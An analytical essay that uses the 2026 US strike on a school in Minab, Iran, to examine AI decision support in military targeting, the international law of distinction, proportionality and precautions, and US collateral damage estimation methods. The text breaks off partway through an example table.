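On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed public account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest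 American targeting error for children this century.

Other counts differ. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a total of at least 175 in March. The US government had not confirmed any figure when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian figures. Airwars, a monitoring group, has since recorded the names and ages of the dead, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) puts the number of schoolchildren among them at more than 100.

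There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. A preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault by 11 March, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

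#### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

In May, the head of US Central Command, which carried out the strike, said that the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The satellite images make it doubtful that the school itself was part of an active base. Even if the wider site was one, that would not make every building there a military objective, and planners would have had more reason to find out what each building was for.

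Central Command officers generated the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026). One analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a US government system that did not connect to the main targeting database, so the people compiling the strike list would not see them.

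Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old, according to CNN reporting summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites until later. This order makes sense for keeping locations current, but a building can change its function without moving, so the error at Minab was left among the last that anyone would find.

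The targeting platform displayed warnings about old records. According to CNN's sources, senior officers saw from these warnings that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", and Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* repeats the phrase. A Bulgarian summary of the same reporting, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца* (2026), adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. Commanders approved some of these targets anyway, and two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

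Requiring a senior officer to sign off on an old record adds no information about the building if the officer has seen only that record. As a check, it resembles a second look at the same image. The officers also had very little time, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Another possible check, review by the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, had mostly disappeared. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. The Los Angeles Times notes that such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and that nobody knows whether one would have led to questions about the school. A review would at least have approached the site differently, because these teams map where civilians are.

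#### What the inquiries have found

The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that analysts finished the first two within a week and that the results indicated the US was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

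That general submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It appears that the report had still not been released by early December. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force publication. Amnesty International USA (2026) describes one from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation.

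A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a September report that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" what the building was before attacking it, and that this was worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack, a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

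The finding about verification looks sound on the facts reported so far. The site operated openly as a school, commercial satellite images showed the playground, and the military's own platform had warnings about old data. Looking at a recent picture of a fixed building is one of the easiest checks a planner can make. The United States chose when to start the war, which weakens the best counterargument, that planners had a great many such buildings to check before it began.

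### The part that AI played at Minab

Commentators linked the strike to AI early on. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Later accounts describe people approving a target from a list that software had helped to prepare. They do not suggest that the missiles selected the school after launch, so Minab is a case about decision support.

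The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders and their staff. Officials told Bloomberg that the school site, with its old military label, was entered into Maven along with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including assessing how targets fitted the operation's objectives. Maven did much of that work in minutes.

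The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

In none of these accounts did an AI classifier mistake the school for a base. The wrong label was already in the records when the site entered Maven. It is not known how Maven ranked the site, whether its users could see how old the record was, or whether a slower process would have caught the error. People made a similar mistake without such software in the Belgrade bombing. The evidence therefore does not establish that AI caused the Minab strike, but officials who worked on the inquiry support the claim that people relied on AI for a check it did not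 provide.

The Bloomberg and CNN accounts also imply different failures. In Bloomberg's, personnel took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance, so they trusted the software to do something it did not do. In CNN's, commanders ignored good information by going ahead despite a warning from the targeting platform. Both accounts could be true of different people using different systems. Better training in Maven's limits would address only the first problem, and another warning would not stop an officer who has already decided to override them.

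The absence of a warning is evidence that a target is sound only if the system would have warned about an unsound one. Software that does not check for old data will pass every out-of-date target, so the absence of a warning from it does not make a target more likely to be correct.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Whether it would have flagged the Minab target depends on which records it can access. If it could read only the main database, it would have found an old entry, which might have been enough to prompt a question, but it would have missed the analyst's note from 2019.

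### What an operator needs in order to disagree

An operator who sees only a marker on a map and a score can agree with the system or have a bad feeling about it. To disagree on good grounds, the operator needs to see:

- What exactly the system claims. "Vehicle with the outline of a launcher" is a claim someone can test, and "target" is not.
- The original image or signal, with enough of the surroundings to notice a farmyard or a playground.
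- The date of each piece of evidence, and the date when someone last confirmed what the object is used for. The date of the last edit to the record is no substitute, because a clerk may only have corrected a spelling.
- Where each piece came from, so that two reports from one informant don't pass for two.
- Anything that counts against the proposal, including analysts' notes in other systems, entries on no-strike lists, and open warnings with the name of whoever overrode them and the reason.
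- How often flags like this one have turned out to be right in this kind of terrain, and what harmless objects the system has confused with this type of target.
- Which checks the system has not made. If it does not look for outdated records, the screen should say so next to the target.
- At least one recent observation that the system did not use, or a way to request one and enough time for it to arrive.
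- A way to answer "no" or "not yet" that stops the file from moving forward and puts the reason into the main database, where the next person to open the record will find it.

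## Judging whether an attack is lawful

Once analysts have confirmed what a target is, a commander still has to decide whether attacking it would be lawful. The commander must judge whether the law allows an attack on this object or person at all, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether another weapon, target or time would do less harm. Software can supply facts for each judgement, but those facts alone do not determine the answer.

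The legal duty to check whether an attack is lawful can fall on operators as well as commanders. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that when states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria took this to mean only the higher levels of command. Most states now read it more broadly. The British military manual extends the duties from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, a drone operator who is free to break off a strike shares the duty, even if somebody else approved the target.

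### Whether the law allows an attack on the target

Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two conditions for attacking an object. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A machine can help with both. It can recognise a tank, count the army lorries that cross a bridge, or locate the building a headquarters is transmitting from. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that some systems already rate the military significance of enemy threats.

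A commander still has to decide whether the facts satisfy the legal terms. If software counts 40 army lorries and 3,000 cars on a bridge each day, the commander knows that the enemy uses the bridge, but the advantage of destroying it depends on what both armies are about to do. If the front is about to move past the bridge, the enemy may not need it next week. The advantage also has to be military. Lawyers generally exclude purely political gains, such as pressure on a government to negotiate, and gains that are only hypothetical.

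Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on their status and conduct. An attacker may target combatants unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other.

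Software can detect that a man has carried a radio onto a roof and stayed there for an hour. Establishing whether he is correcting artillery fire or trying to reach his family is much harder. Vestner expects that armed forces using AI will infer participation in hostilities from observable behaviour, perhaps by defining in advance which patterns count. This would treat similar cases alike, but a pattern that wrongly counted one civilian as a participant would do the same to every civilian who takes a radio onto a roof to get a signal.

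### Whether the expected harm is excessive

If the target is lawful, the commander must apply the rule of proportionality, which compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. The rule does not compare civilian deaths with enemy deaths, or one side's losses with the other's. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding, so an unexpectedly high death toll does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

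Software can estimate how many people are in a building, how many a given bomb would kill, and some military effects, such as how long a damaged radar would be out of service. But it can't observe how many deaths disabling the radar would justify. The US *Law of War Manual* cautions that the comparison between harm and military advantage does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because it is often between "unlike quantities and values".

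The usual legal standard is the judgement of a reasonable commander. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor observed that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories would not always agree in close cases. Two commanders might reach opposite decisions about the same attack and both act lawfully, although there are attacks that no reasonable commander would approve.

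The ICRC has suggested that very extensive civilian losses are unlawful whatever the military advantage. Vestner reports that critics think this confuses "extensive" with "excessive".

### Whether another way would do less harm

An attack can be unlawful even if the expected harm is not excessive, because attackers must also follow the rule of precautions. This rule covers the choice of means and methods as well as the choice of target. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one whose attack they expect to endanger civilians least.

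Software can probably help most by finding alternative ways to carry out an attack. A tired planner may think of three, while a program can compare hundreds of combinations of munition, fuse, angle and time of day. It can also search a communications network for other targets, such as a relay mast on an empty hill, and destroying the mast would silence a headquarters as effectively as bombing its building.

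But the program is limited to the kinds of option its designers included. A tool for choosing munitions may never suggest jamming a transmitter or telephoning the residents to warn them. People also have to judge whether destroying the mast would offer a similar advantage if the enemy could repair it in a day, and whether waiting until morning is feasible when an assault might begin at dawn.

Attackers have to look for alternatives before making the final decision on proportionality, because a better option changes the harm to be weighed. A commander who asks only whether eight deaths would be excessive may never discover that they were avoidable. Dorsey's article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment.

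### A command post in an apartment block

Suppose a system correctly reports an enemy command post on the third floor of a six-storey apartment block. Intercepted signals, a source inside the building and the movements of staff officers all confirm the report. The software also estimates that destroying the post at two in the morning would kill eight civilians, and this estimate is as good as such estimates can be.

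Even when an operator can fully trust the identification of a command post on one floor of a residential building, the residents' expected deaths still count in the proportionality assessment. The command post makes at least that floor a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether the whole building becomes one, but the residents remain civilians on either view.

The lawfulness of the attack depends on facts that the identification and the estimate do not include:

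| What else the commander knows | Expected civilian deaths | Legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The post is directing an assault that will overrun a town before dawn, and no other attack would stop it in time. | 8 | The harm may not be excessive, though a reasonable commander could still refuse. |
| The staff have a second post ready and would be working again within minutes. | 8 | The harm is excessive, because the attack would gain almost nothing. |
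| The post will not matter until next week, and most residents leave for work by nine. | 8 now, 2 at ten in the morning | The commander must wait, because the later attack offers the same advantage with fewer deaths. |

The system's report is the same, and correct, in all three cases. A better system might have data on the second post or the residents' working hours, and could report it to the commander. But if the town is about to fall, somebody still has to decide whether stopping the assault justifies the expected deaths of eight people, and more facts about the building cannot settle that question.

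Suppose the display marks the attack green because eight is below the number at which a colonel has to ask a general for approval. The marker shows that the colonel has the authority to decide, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the attack is lawful. An accurate identification next to the marker makes this mistake easier to make, because the operator has good reason to trust the rest of the screen.

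### Turning legal terms into numbers

Vestner argues that AI will make the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. The law uses open terms such as "definite", "feasible" and "excessive", while software needs exact parameters. Armed forces that use AI for targeting will therefore have to specify how they interpret these terms. He thinks the standard will probably shift from a reasonable commander acting in good faith towards statistical certainty at levels set beforehand.

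He also expects the change to spread to attacks planned without AI, because an organisation finds it simpler to use one set of definitions throughout. If allies share their definitions, the law itself could become more determinate. States may resist this, since vague terms leave them more freedom.

Vestner's simplest example is doubt. A force might decide that 80% certainty that an object is making an effective contribution to military action is enough to rule out doubt. He argues that the figure could never be below 50%, because uncertainty would then outweigh certainty. One benefit of publishing the figure is that people outside the force could object if they thought it was too low.

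It would also expose disagreements that the present wording hides. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Norway's figure would be just over 50%, and the others would presumably be much higher. Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Vestner accepts that thresholds could vary with the situation, so their views are closer than they first appear. But someone would then have to set the threshold for each situation.

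Numerical thresholds work less well for precautions. In one of Vestner's examples, a force might treat a precaution as not feasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and also conflicts sharply with military constraints. The percentage alone would be a poor guide. A telephone warning with a 15% chance of emptying a block of sixty residents would move nine people out of danger on average, and it might barely hinder the attack if the target is a fixed bunker. The condition about military constraints would keep the force from automatically rejecting this warning, but applying that condition requires the kind of judgement that the percentage was supposed to replace.

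Proportionality is harder still to judge, because no sensor reading or casualty record can show how much weight each life should have. Vestner describes a computational model, published in 2022, that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage, adds probabilities, and compares the results. In a much simplified version, destroying the command post has a value of 60, and the harm is the eight expected deaths multiplied by a weight for each life. The attack is proportionate if that weight is 5, which makes the harm 40, but excessive if it is 8, which makes the harm 64.

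Such a model is objective in the sense that it gives the same answer whoever runs it. This is useful because commanders can be inconsistent and may overvalue their own side's advantage. But the model can also repeat the same mistake every time it is used. The person who chose the weight made the main judgement, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the command post or the people living above it.

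Dorsey is much less hopeful about the use of numbers in targeting, which her article traces from the Vietnam War to current AI. She argues that relying too heavily on computational models could displace the contextual, qualitative judgement that a lawful proportionality decision needs, and could make civilian harm seem normal. One familiar example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval.

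Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. An attack expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one lorry of rations falls below it, although the harm is plainly excessive. An attack expected to kill eleven might stop an assault on a whole town, and could be lawful. Officers who treat ten as the number of deaths they are allowed to cause are using the cut-off instead of the legal test, whereas treating it only as a reason to involve a more senior officer adds a second judgement to their own. Dorsey's warning therefore applies most strongly to forces whose officers have stopped asking whether attacks below the cut-off are justified. It is a much weaker reason to avoid using numbers to describe the facts.

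### The argument that a person must judge

Many lawyers conclude that a person has to make the legal judgement. They argue that the law of targeting places its duties on persons, and that proportionality requires comparing unlike things by the standard of a reasonable commander, which no present system can do.

#### The law places its duties on persons

The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons wrote in a June 2026 draft text that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and few people dispute this. But a person can be responsible for a task without doing every part of it. A company director is responsible for accounts that software has added up, and an attacker may likewise use a computer to carry out part of a legal duty.

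The ICRC takes a stricter position. According to Sari's summary of its 2026 paper, the ICRC accepts that machines may perform some technical tasks but insists that judgements about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes". This includes judging whether an object is a military objective, which the ICRC thinks depends too much on context and values for a general target profile to capture.

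Sari replies that verifying a target mixes technical and legal work. A person or machine has to gather information, assess its reliability, decide which legal category the object belongs to, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. A weapon that matches a radar signal to a stored profile does some of this work, and it is hard to say at what point the work becomes legal rather than technical.

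He also argues that the ICRC's position would make every weapon that chooses its own target unlawful. The duty to verify concerns the particular object that the attacker will hit, but when a commander activates such a weapon, there is no particular object to assess yet. The weapon could therefore be lawful only if a machine may make part of the legal assessment. Some scholars accept that all such weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC and most states do not.

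The ICRC answers that a person can assess in advance all the strikes the weapon might make, if strict limits on targets, area and time make them foreseeable. This may be workable in an empty stretch of desert, but in a town the commander would have to foresee a great deal. Sari's argument therefore succeeds against an absolute ban on delegating legal assessments, but the case for the ICRC's practical limits remains strong.

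Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets requires human involvement where people can feasibly verify them with more confidence than the machine can, other things being equal. He would let a machine do all the verifying only where it can reach the required certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

#### Proportionality compares unlike things

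The second premise, that lives and military advantage are different in kind, is also true, but it does not by itself show that a machine cannot compare them. People compare unlike things all the time, sometimes with numbers. A public health service, for example, has to decide how much to spend to prolong a patient's life.

The greater obstacle is that nobody has agreed on how many lives a given military advantage can justify. A developer might avoid the problem by training software on experienced commanders' past decisions to predict what they would approve. The software would then reproduce what commanders usually do, including their mistakes. Those decisions may not meet the legal standard, which is what a reasonable commander would do.

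#### No present system can make the comparison

Sari reports almost universal agreement that AI at its current level cannot make the contextual, value-based judgements that proportionality requires. This could become false as the technology changes, and it already needs qualifying, because a language model can write a fluent proportionality assessment and the computational model that Vestner describes can produce a verdict.

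It is hard to show that such a verdict deserves trust. Testers could check a system against extreme cases, such as flattening an occupied hospital to kill one guard. But they have no agreed answers for close cases, where help would be most valuable, because reasonable commanders disagree. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that nobody has shown that a system can make the comparison well enough to be relied on, which is still sufficient for a commander who has to decide immediately.

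#### What follows

Even if all three premises are true, an armed force can avoid attacks that require the comparison instead of having a person make it. Sari describes programming an autonomous weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects. This requires less capable technology, but it severely limits the weapon's usefulness, and in many places it would be hard to avoid every risk to civilian property. The weapon could instead send what its sensors have found to a person, who would judge the harm before the weapon strikes. That would slow the attack and require a working communications link.

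The argument therefore supports a narrower rule. For now, when a force expects an attack to harm civilians, a person should decide whether that harm would be excessive. The person also needs enough time and information to refuse the attack.

If a future system matched the judgement of good commanders, the case for having a person make every comparison would be weaker. Legal duties would still fall on people, so someone would need to understand the system's reasons well enough to adopt the decision and take responsibility for it.

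The Israeli military says that people already make these judgements. Responding in April 2024 to press reports about its targeting in Gaza, it described its information systems as merely tools that help intelligence analysts. It said that analysts must independently examine whether a proposed target meets the definitions in international law and in its own directives. Its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target, and it said that it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive damage. Only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Defenders of the procedure describe a "target room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets.

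This written procedure fits the argument about who should decide well, because the software supplies information while people compare harm with advantage. It also rules out approving attacks by category. But the dispute is about practice, including how long analysts spent on each target and whether they examined it independently of what the software had proposed, and a written procedure cannot settle it.

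### Access to legal advice

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders "at the appropriate level". It does not require a lawyer to approve every attack, and it gives advisers no veto. In Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), a lawyer explains that an American commander may override legal advice but risks legal liability by doing so.

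An adviser can help most where software tends to hide a choice. For the attack on the command post, she might ask why it has to take place at two in the morning, what the staff would do if they lost the building, or who decided that eight deaths were acceptable. She can also explain that a green marker does not mean the attack is lawful. But like any other check, her advice adds little if the same screen is her only source of information.

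The United States never ratified the Protocol, so it has no treaty duty under Article 82. But its own policies provide for legal advice to commanders, and federal law protects the independence of judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers who give that advice.

On 11 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of how the armed services divide their legal work. An official news report, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), quotes his demand for a "ruthless, no-excuses review". The Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses) issued the order as *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026). The order gave the services 45 days to report and required them to plan to complete any changes within six months of its issue.

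The order recommends leaving the law of armed conflict and other operational law to judge advocates, and giving most commercial, property and procurement law to civilian general counsels. All recommendations must preserve the judge advocates' legal independence. Hegseth said duplicated work had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). If the services move lawyers from property disputes to operational headquarters, commanders could get legal advice more easily.

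Critics expect the opposite. The lawyer quoted by Federal News Network thinks the services could come back with far fewer judge advocates, and that some senior leaders want lawyers who will agree with them. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and judge advocate, told Defense One (2026) that Hegseth's message was hypocritical because Hegseth had earlier fired the services' top military lawyers. Lepper thought the firings had signalled that lawyers should have little influence over operations.

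A separate review covers the whole military legal system. Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reports that Hegseth created a panel for the review in an 8 May memorandum, after disbanding an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress. The Pentagon's general counsel oversees the new panel, which reports to Hegseth. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon news item from 4 November whose headline still described a review of the legal system as forthcoming.

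On paper, the March order favours lawyers who work on operations, and it does not show that commanders have lost access to legal advice. Its effect will depend on how many of these lawyers the services keep and where they serve. It will also depend on whether judge advocates expect to be punished for advising against an attack, which is harder to measure. If they do, a commander may have a lawyer present and still not hear the lawyer's objections.

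### Reviewing a weapon and judging an attack

The legal review of a new weapon is a separate task. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy.

An Article 36 review covers a kind of weapon and its expected uses. Reviewers might ask whether a loitering munition can distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry in the terrain where the force plans to use it. They might approve it for open country on condition that nobody activates it over a town. They cannot judge whether a later attack on a launcher beside a farmhouse would be lawful, because they don't know who will be in the farmhouse.

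Legal approval of a weapon system is some evidence that a force can use it lawfully within the conditions the reviewers set, but almost no evidence that a particular attack is lawful, just as approving a rifle does not determine whom a soldier may shoot. A commander who reasons that "the lawyers approved this system" has therefore confused approving a weapon with judging an attack. A sound judgement about an attack also cannot make a prohibited weapon lawful.

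It is less clear how Article 36 applies to decision-support software. Sari notes that an autonomous weapon falls under the rules on weapons because it applies force itself. Software that only recommends targets does not apply force itself, and lawyers disagree about whether it can count as a "means or method of warfare". A state could review it anyway, given how much it can shape a commander's choices.

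Another difficulty is that a system may change after the review. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that, according to its manufacturer, uses AI to learn the characteristics of targets before a strike. If such a weapon adjusted its own target profiles or the certainty required for a match, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a human legal decision or making a new one. A software update by the manufacturer could have a similar effect. In either case, the reviewers would have assessed an earlier version, and a commander would need to know whether anyone had examined the current one.

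## Estimating the harm an attack will do

In the apartment-block example, the commander had an estimate of eight civilian deaths. Armed forces produce such figures through collateral damage estimation, which predicts how many civilians an attack on a correctly identified target will harm. How far a commander should rely on the figure depends on which inputs were measured, which were assumed, and which harms the estimate leaves out.

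The most detailed public account of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces. A classified version has since replaced it, and Defense Daily reports that US Central Command has used the newer version. A Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus for an estimation course (August 2026) still lists the casualty worksheet and the tables of weapon effects, so the basic method is probably still in use.

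### How planners reach a number

If nobody has positively identified the target, the process stops. Otherwise an analyst looks up the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses more than an accepted level of danger to civilians. The radius combines the reach of the blast and fragments with two errors: how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint, and how far the target may be from its recorded position. If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90% of targets are within 8 metres of their recorded positions, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

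The analyst draws this radius around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. The first circle is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If the circle contains no civilian objects and the target raises no special concerns, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise, the analyst goes through up to three more levels, each of which shrinks the circle by setting tighter conditions on the weapon. At the fourth level, for example, most guided bombs must explode underground or inside the target. At the first three levels, a "low" estimate still allows for a chance of just under 10% that a person standing in the open will be seriously wounded.

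If civilian objects remain inside the smallest circle, the analyst estimates casualties at a fifth level. Targets that also serve civilians always go to this level. For each building, the formula is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

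In an example with invented numbers, the farmhouse beside the lorry has two floors of 40 by 30 feet, or 2,400 square feet in total. Half of that area is inside the circle, and one corner of the house is in the circle's inner half. If the tables give three people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 1.2 × 3 × 1 = 3.6, which the analyst rounds up to four. If they give one person per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 1.2, which rounds up to two.

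Planners then try to reduce the harm. They might move the aimpoint to the far side of the lorry, so that only the outer half of the circle reaches the house and covers a quarter of it. The night estimate falls to 0.6 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.45, which is rounded up to one. They can also change the fuse or the direction of approach, or take account of walls that would shield people. Some of these techniques protect one group at the expense of another. For example, a bomb that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors.

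Finally, the estimate helps determine who may approve the attack. Under the 2015 instruction, planners compared it with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of three, the original plan for the farmhouse would be rated "high" at night and "low" by day, so the analyst would mark it for a daytime attack only. A "high" estimate needed approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated the decision.

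US doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the outlet that such a value forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable. With a cut-off of three, however, attacks expected to cause three casualties were labelled "low", which could mislead in the same way as the green marker in the apartment-block example.

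### Which numbers are weakest

The inputs differ a good deal in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon effects | Tests, combat observations and computer models | Ground unlike the rolling terrain and soft soil behind the tables |
| Structure | An analyst's reading of images | Old images, or a wrong guess about the building's construction or use |
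| People present | Tables of typical density by building use and time of day, or recent observation | Flight, holidays, families sheltering together |
| Mitigation | A list of approved techniques | Enemy fire that forces the pilot to approach from another direction |
| Approval level | Rules of engagement | Nothing in the physical sense, because it is a policy choice |

The number of people present is usually the weakest input. The tables imply about seven people in the farmhouse at night. If the family has fled, there are none. If relatives from the shelled town have moved in, bringing the total to 15, the same formula gives 7.5 casualties, which rounds to eight, twice the original estimate. Tables based on normal life are least reliable in the places where forces most need them, because war makes people move.

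Analysts may replace the tables with recent observation, but the refined estimate is valid only while somebody keeps the observation up to date. If the newest image is 90 or more days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the extra risk. Even a newer image might have been taken before the relatives arrived.

The weapon data also have gaps. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although troops had seen it cause significant harm. On flat, open ground, fragments can travel much farther than the tables indicate.

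Analysts round upwards and the density tables use standard maximum figures, so the estimate is cautious in many cases, but it is not an upper limit. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the model because it may overestimate casualties in some cases and underestimate them in others. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count. Similarly, the French forces' doctrine centre calls its own method a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework (CICDE, 2014).

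Software can do the arithmetic instantly and perhaps count the floors better than a tired analyst. But if it takes the number of residents from the same table the analyst would use, that number is no more accurate. An operator needs to know whether an estimate of four residents came from watching the house last night or from a table about houses in general.

### What the estimate leaves out

Analysts following the 2015 method do not count secondary explosions or passers-by whose presence they cannot predict. The estimate therefore leaves out the owner of the bicycle leaning against the lorry, unless somebody sees him and updates it. If the lorry has been correctly identified as a launcher, the estimate may also be too low because the rockets could explode and destroy the farmhouse.

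Troops under time pressure may use a "field" estimate, often made by aircrew or a forward observer. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the method and say it can increase risk. They require no formal estimate for tank guns and many aircraft guns.

Delayed harm is harder to include in the formula. Specialists analyse some dangers separately, including chemical clouds and flooding from damaged dams. But the casualty worksheet has no entry for a patient who dies because a hospital loses power, or for a child who falls ill after a water plant stops working.

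A US attack on Ras Issa port in Yemen in April 2025 killed 80 civilians and injured more than 170, according to a Pentagon finding cited in Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). The port is an entry point for humanitarian aid. An analyst could estimate how many people were on the docks, but would need a very different kind of study to predict who might later go without food or medicine. Many lawyers think attackers must consider indirect harm they can foresee, but disagree about how far ahead this duty extends.

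### Three ways an attack can harm civilians

Expected incidental harm is harm to civilians from an attack that hits its intended target, such as the death of someone asleep in a farmhouse when a bomb destroys the launcher outside. An unintended engagement is the use of force against something the operator did not mean to attack, such as a civilian lorry carrying pipe. A malfunction is a failure of the weapon itself, such as a jammed fin that sends the bomb into the next farm.

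The US directive on autonomous weapons defines unintended engagements more broadly, to include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on the correct launcher could therefore count as one if it caused far too much harm to the people nearby. Misidentification and excessive collateral damage need different remedies, because a better target profile would help to avoid hitting a load of pipe mistaken for a launcher but would not protect a family living next to a real one.

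An example shows why it helps to calculate the three separately. Suppose a weapon has these possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Civilian deaths expected if it happens | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
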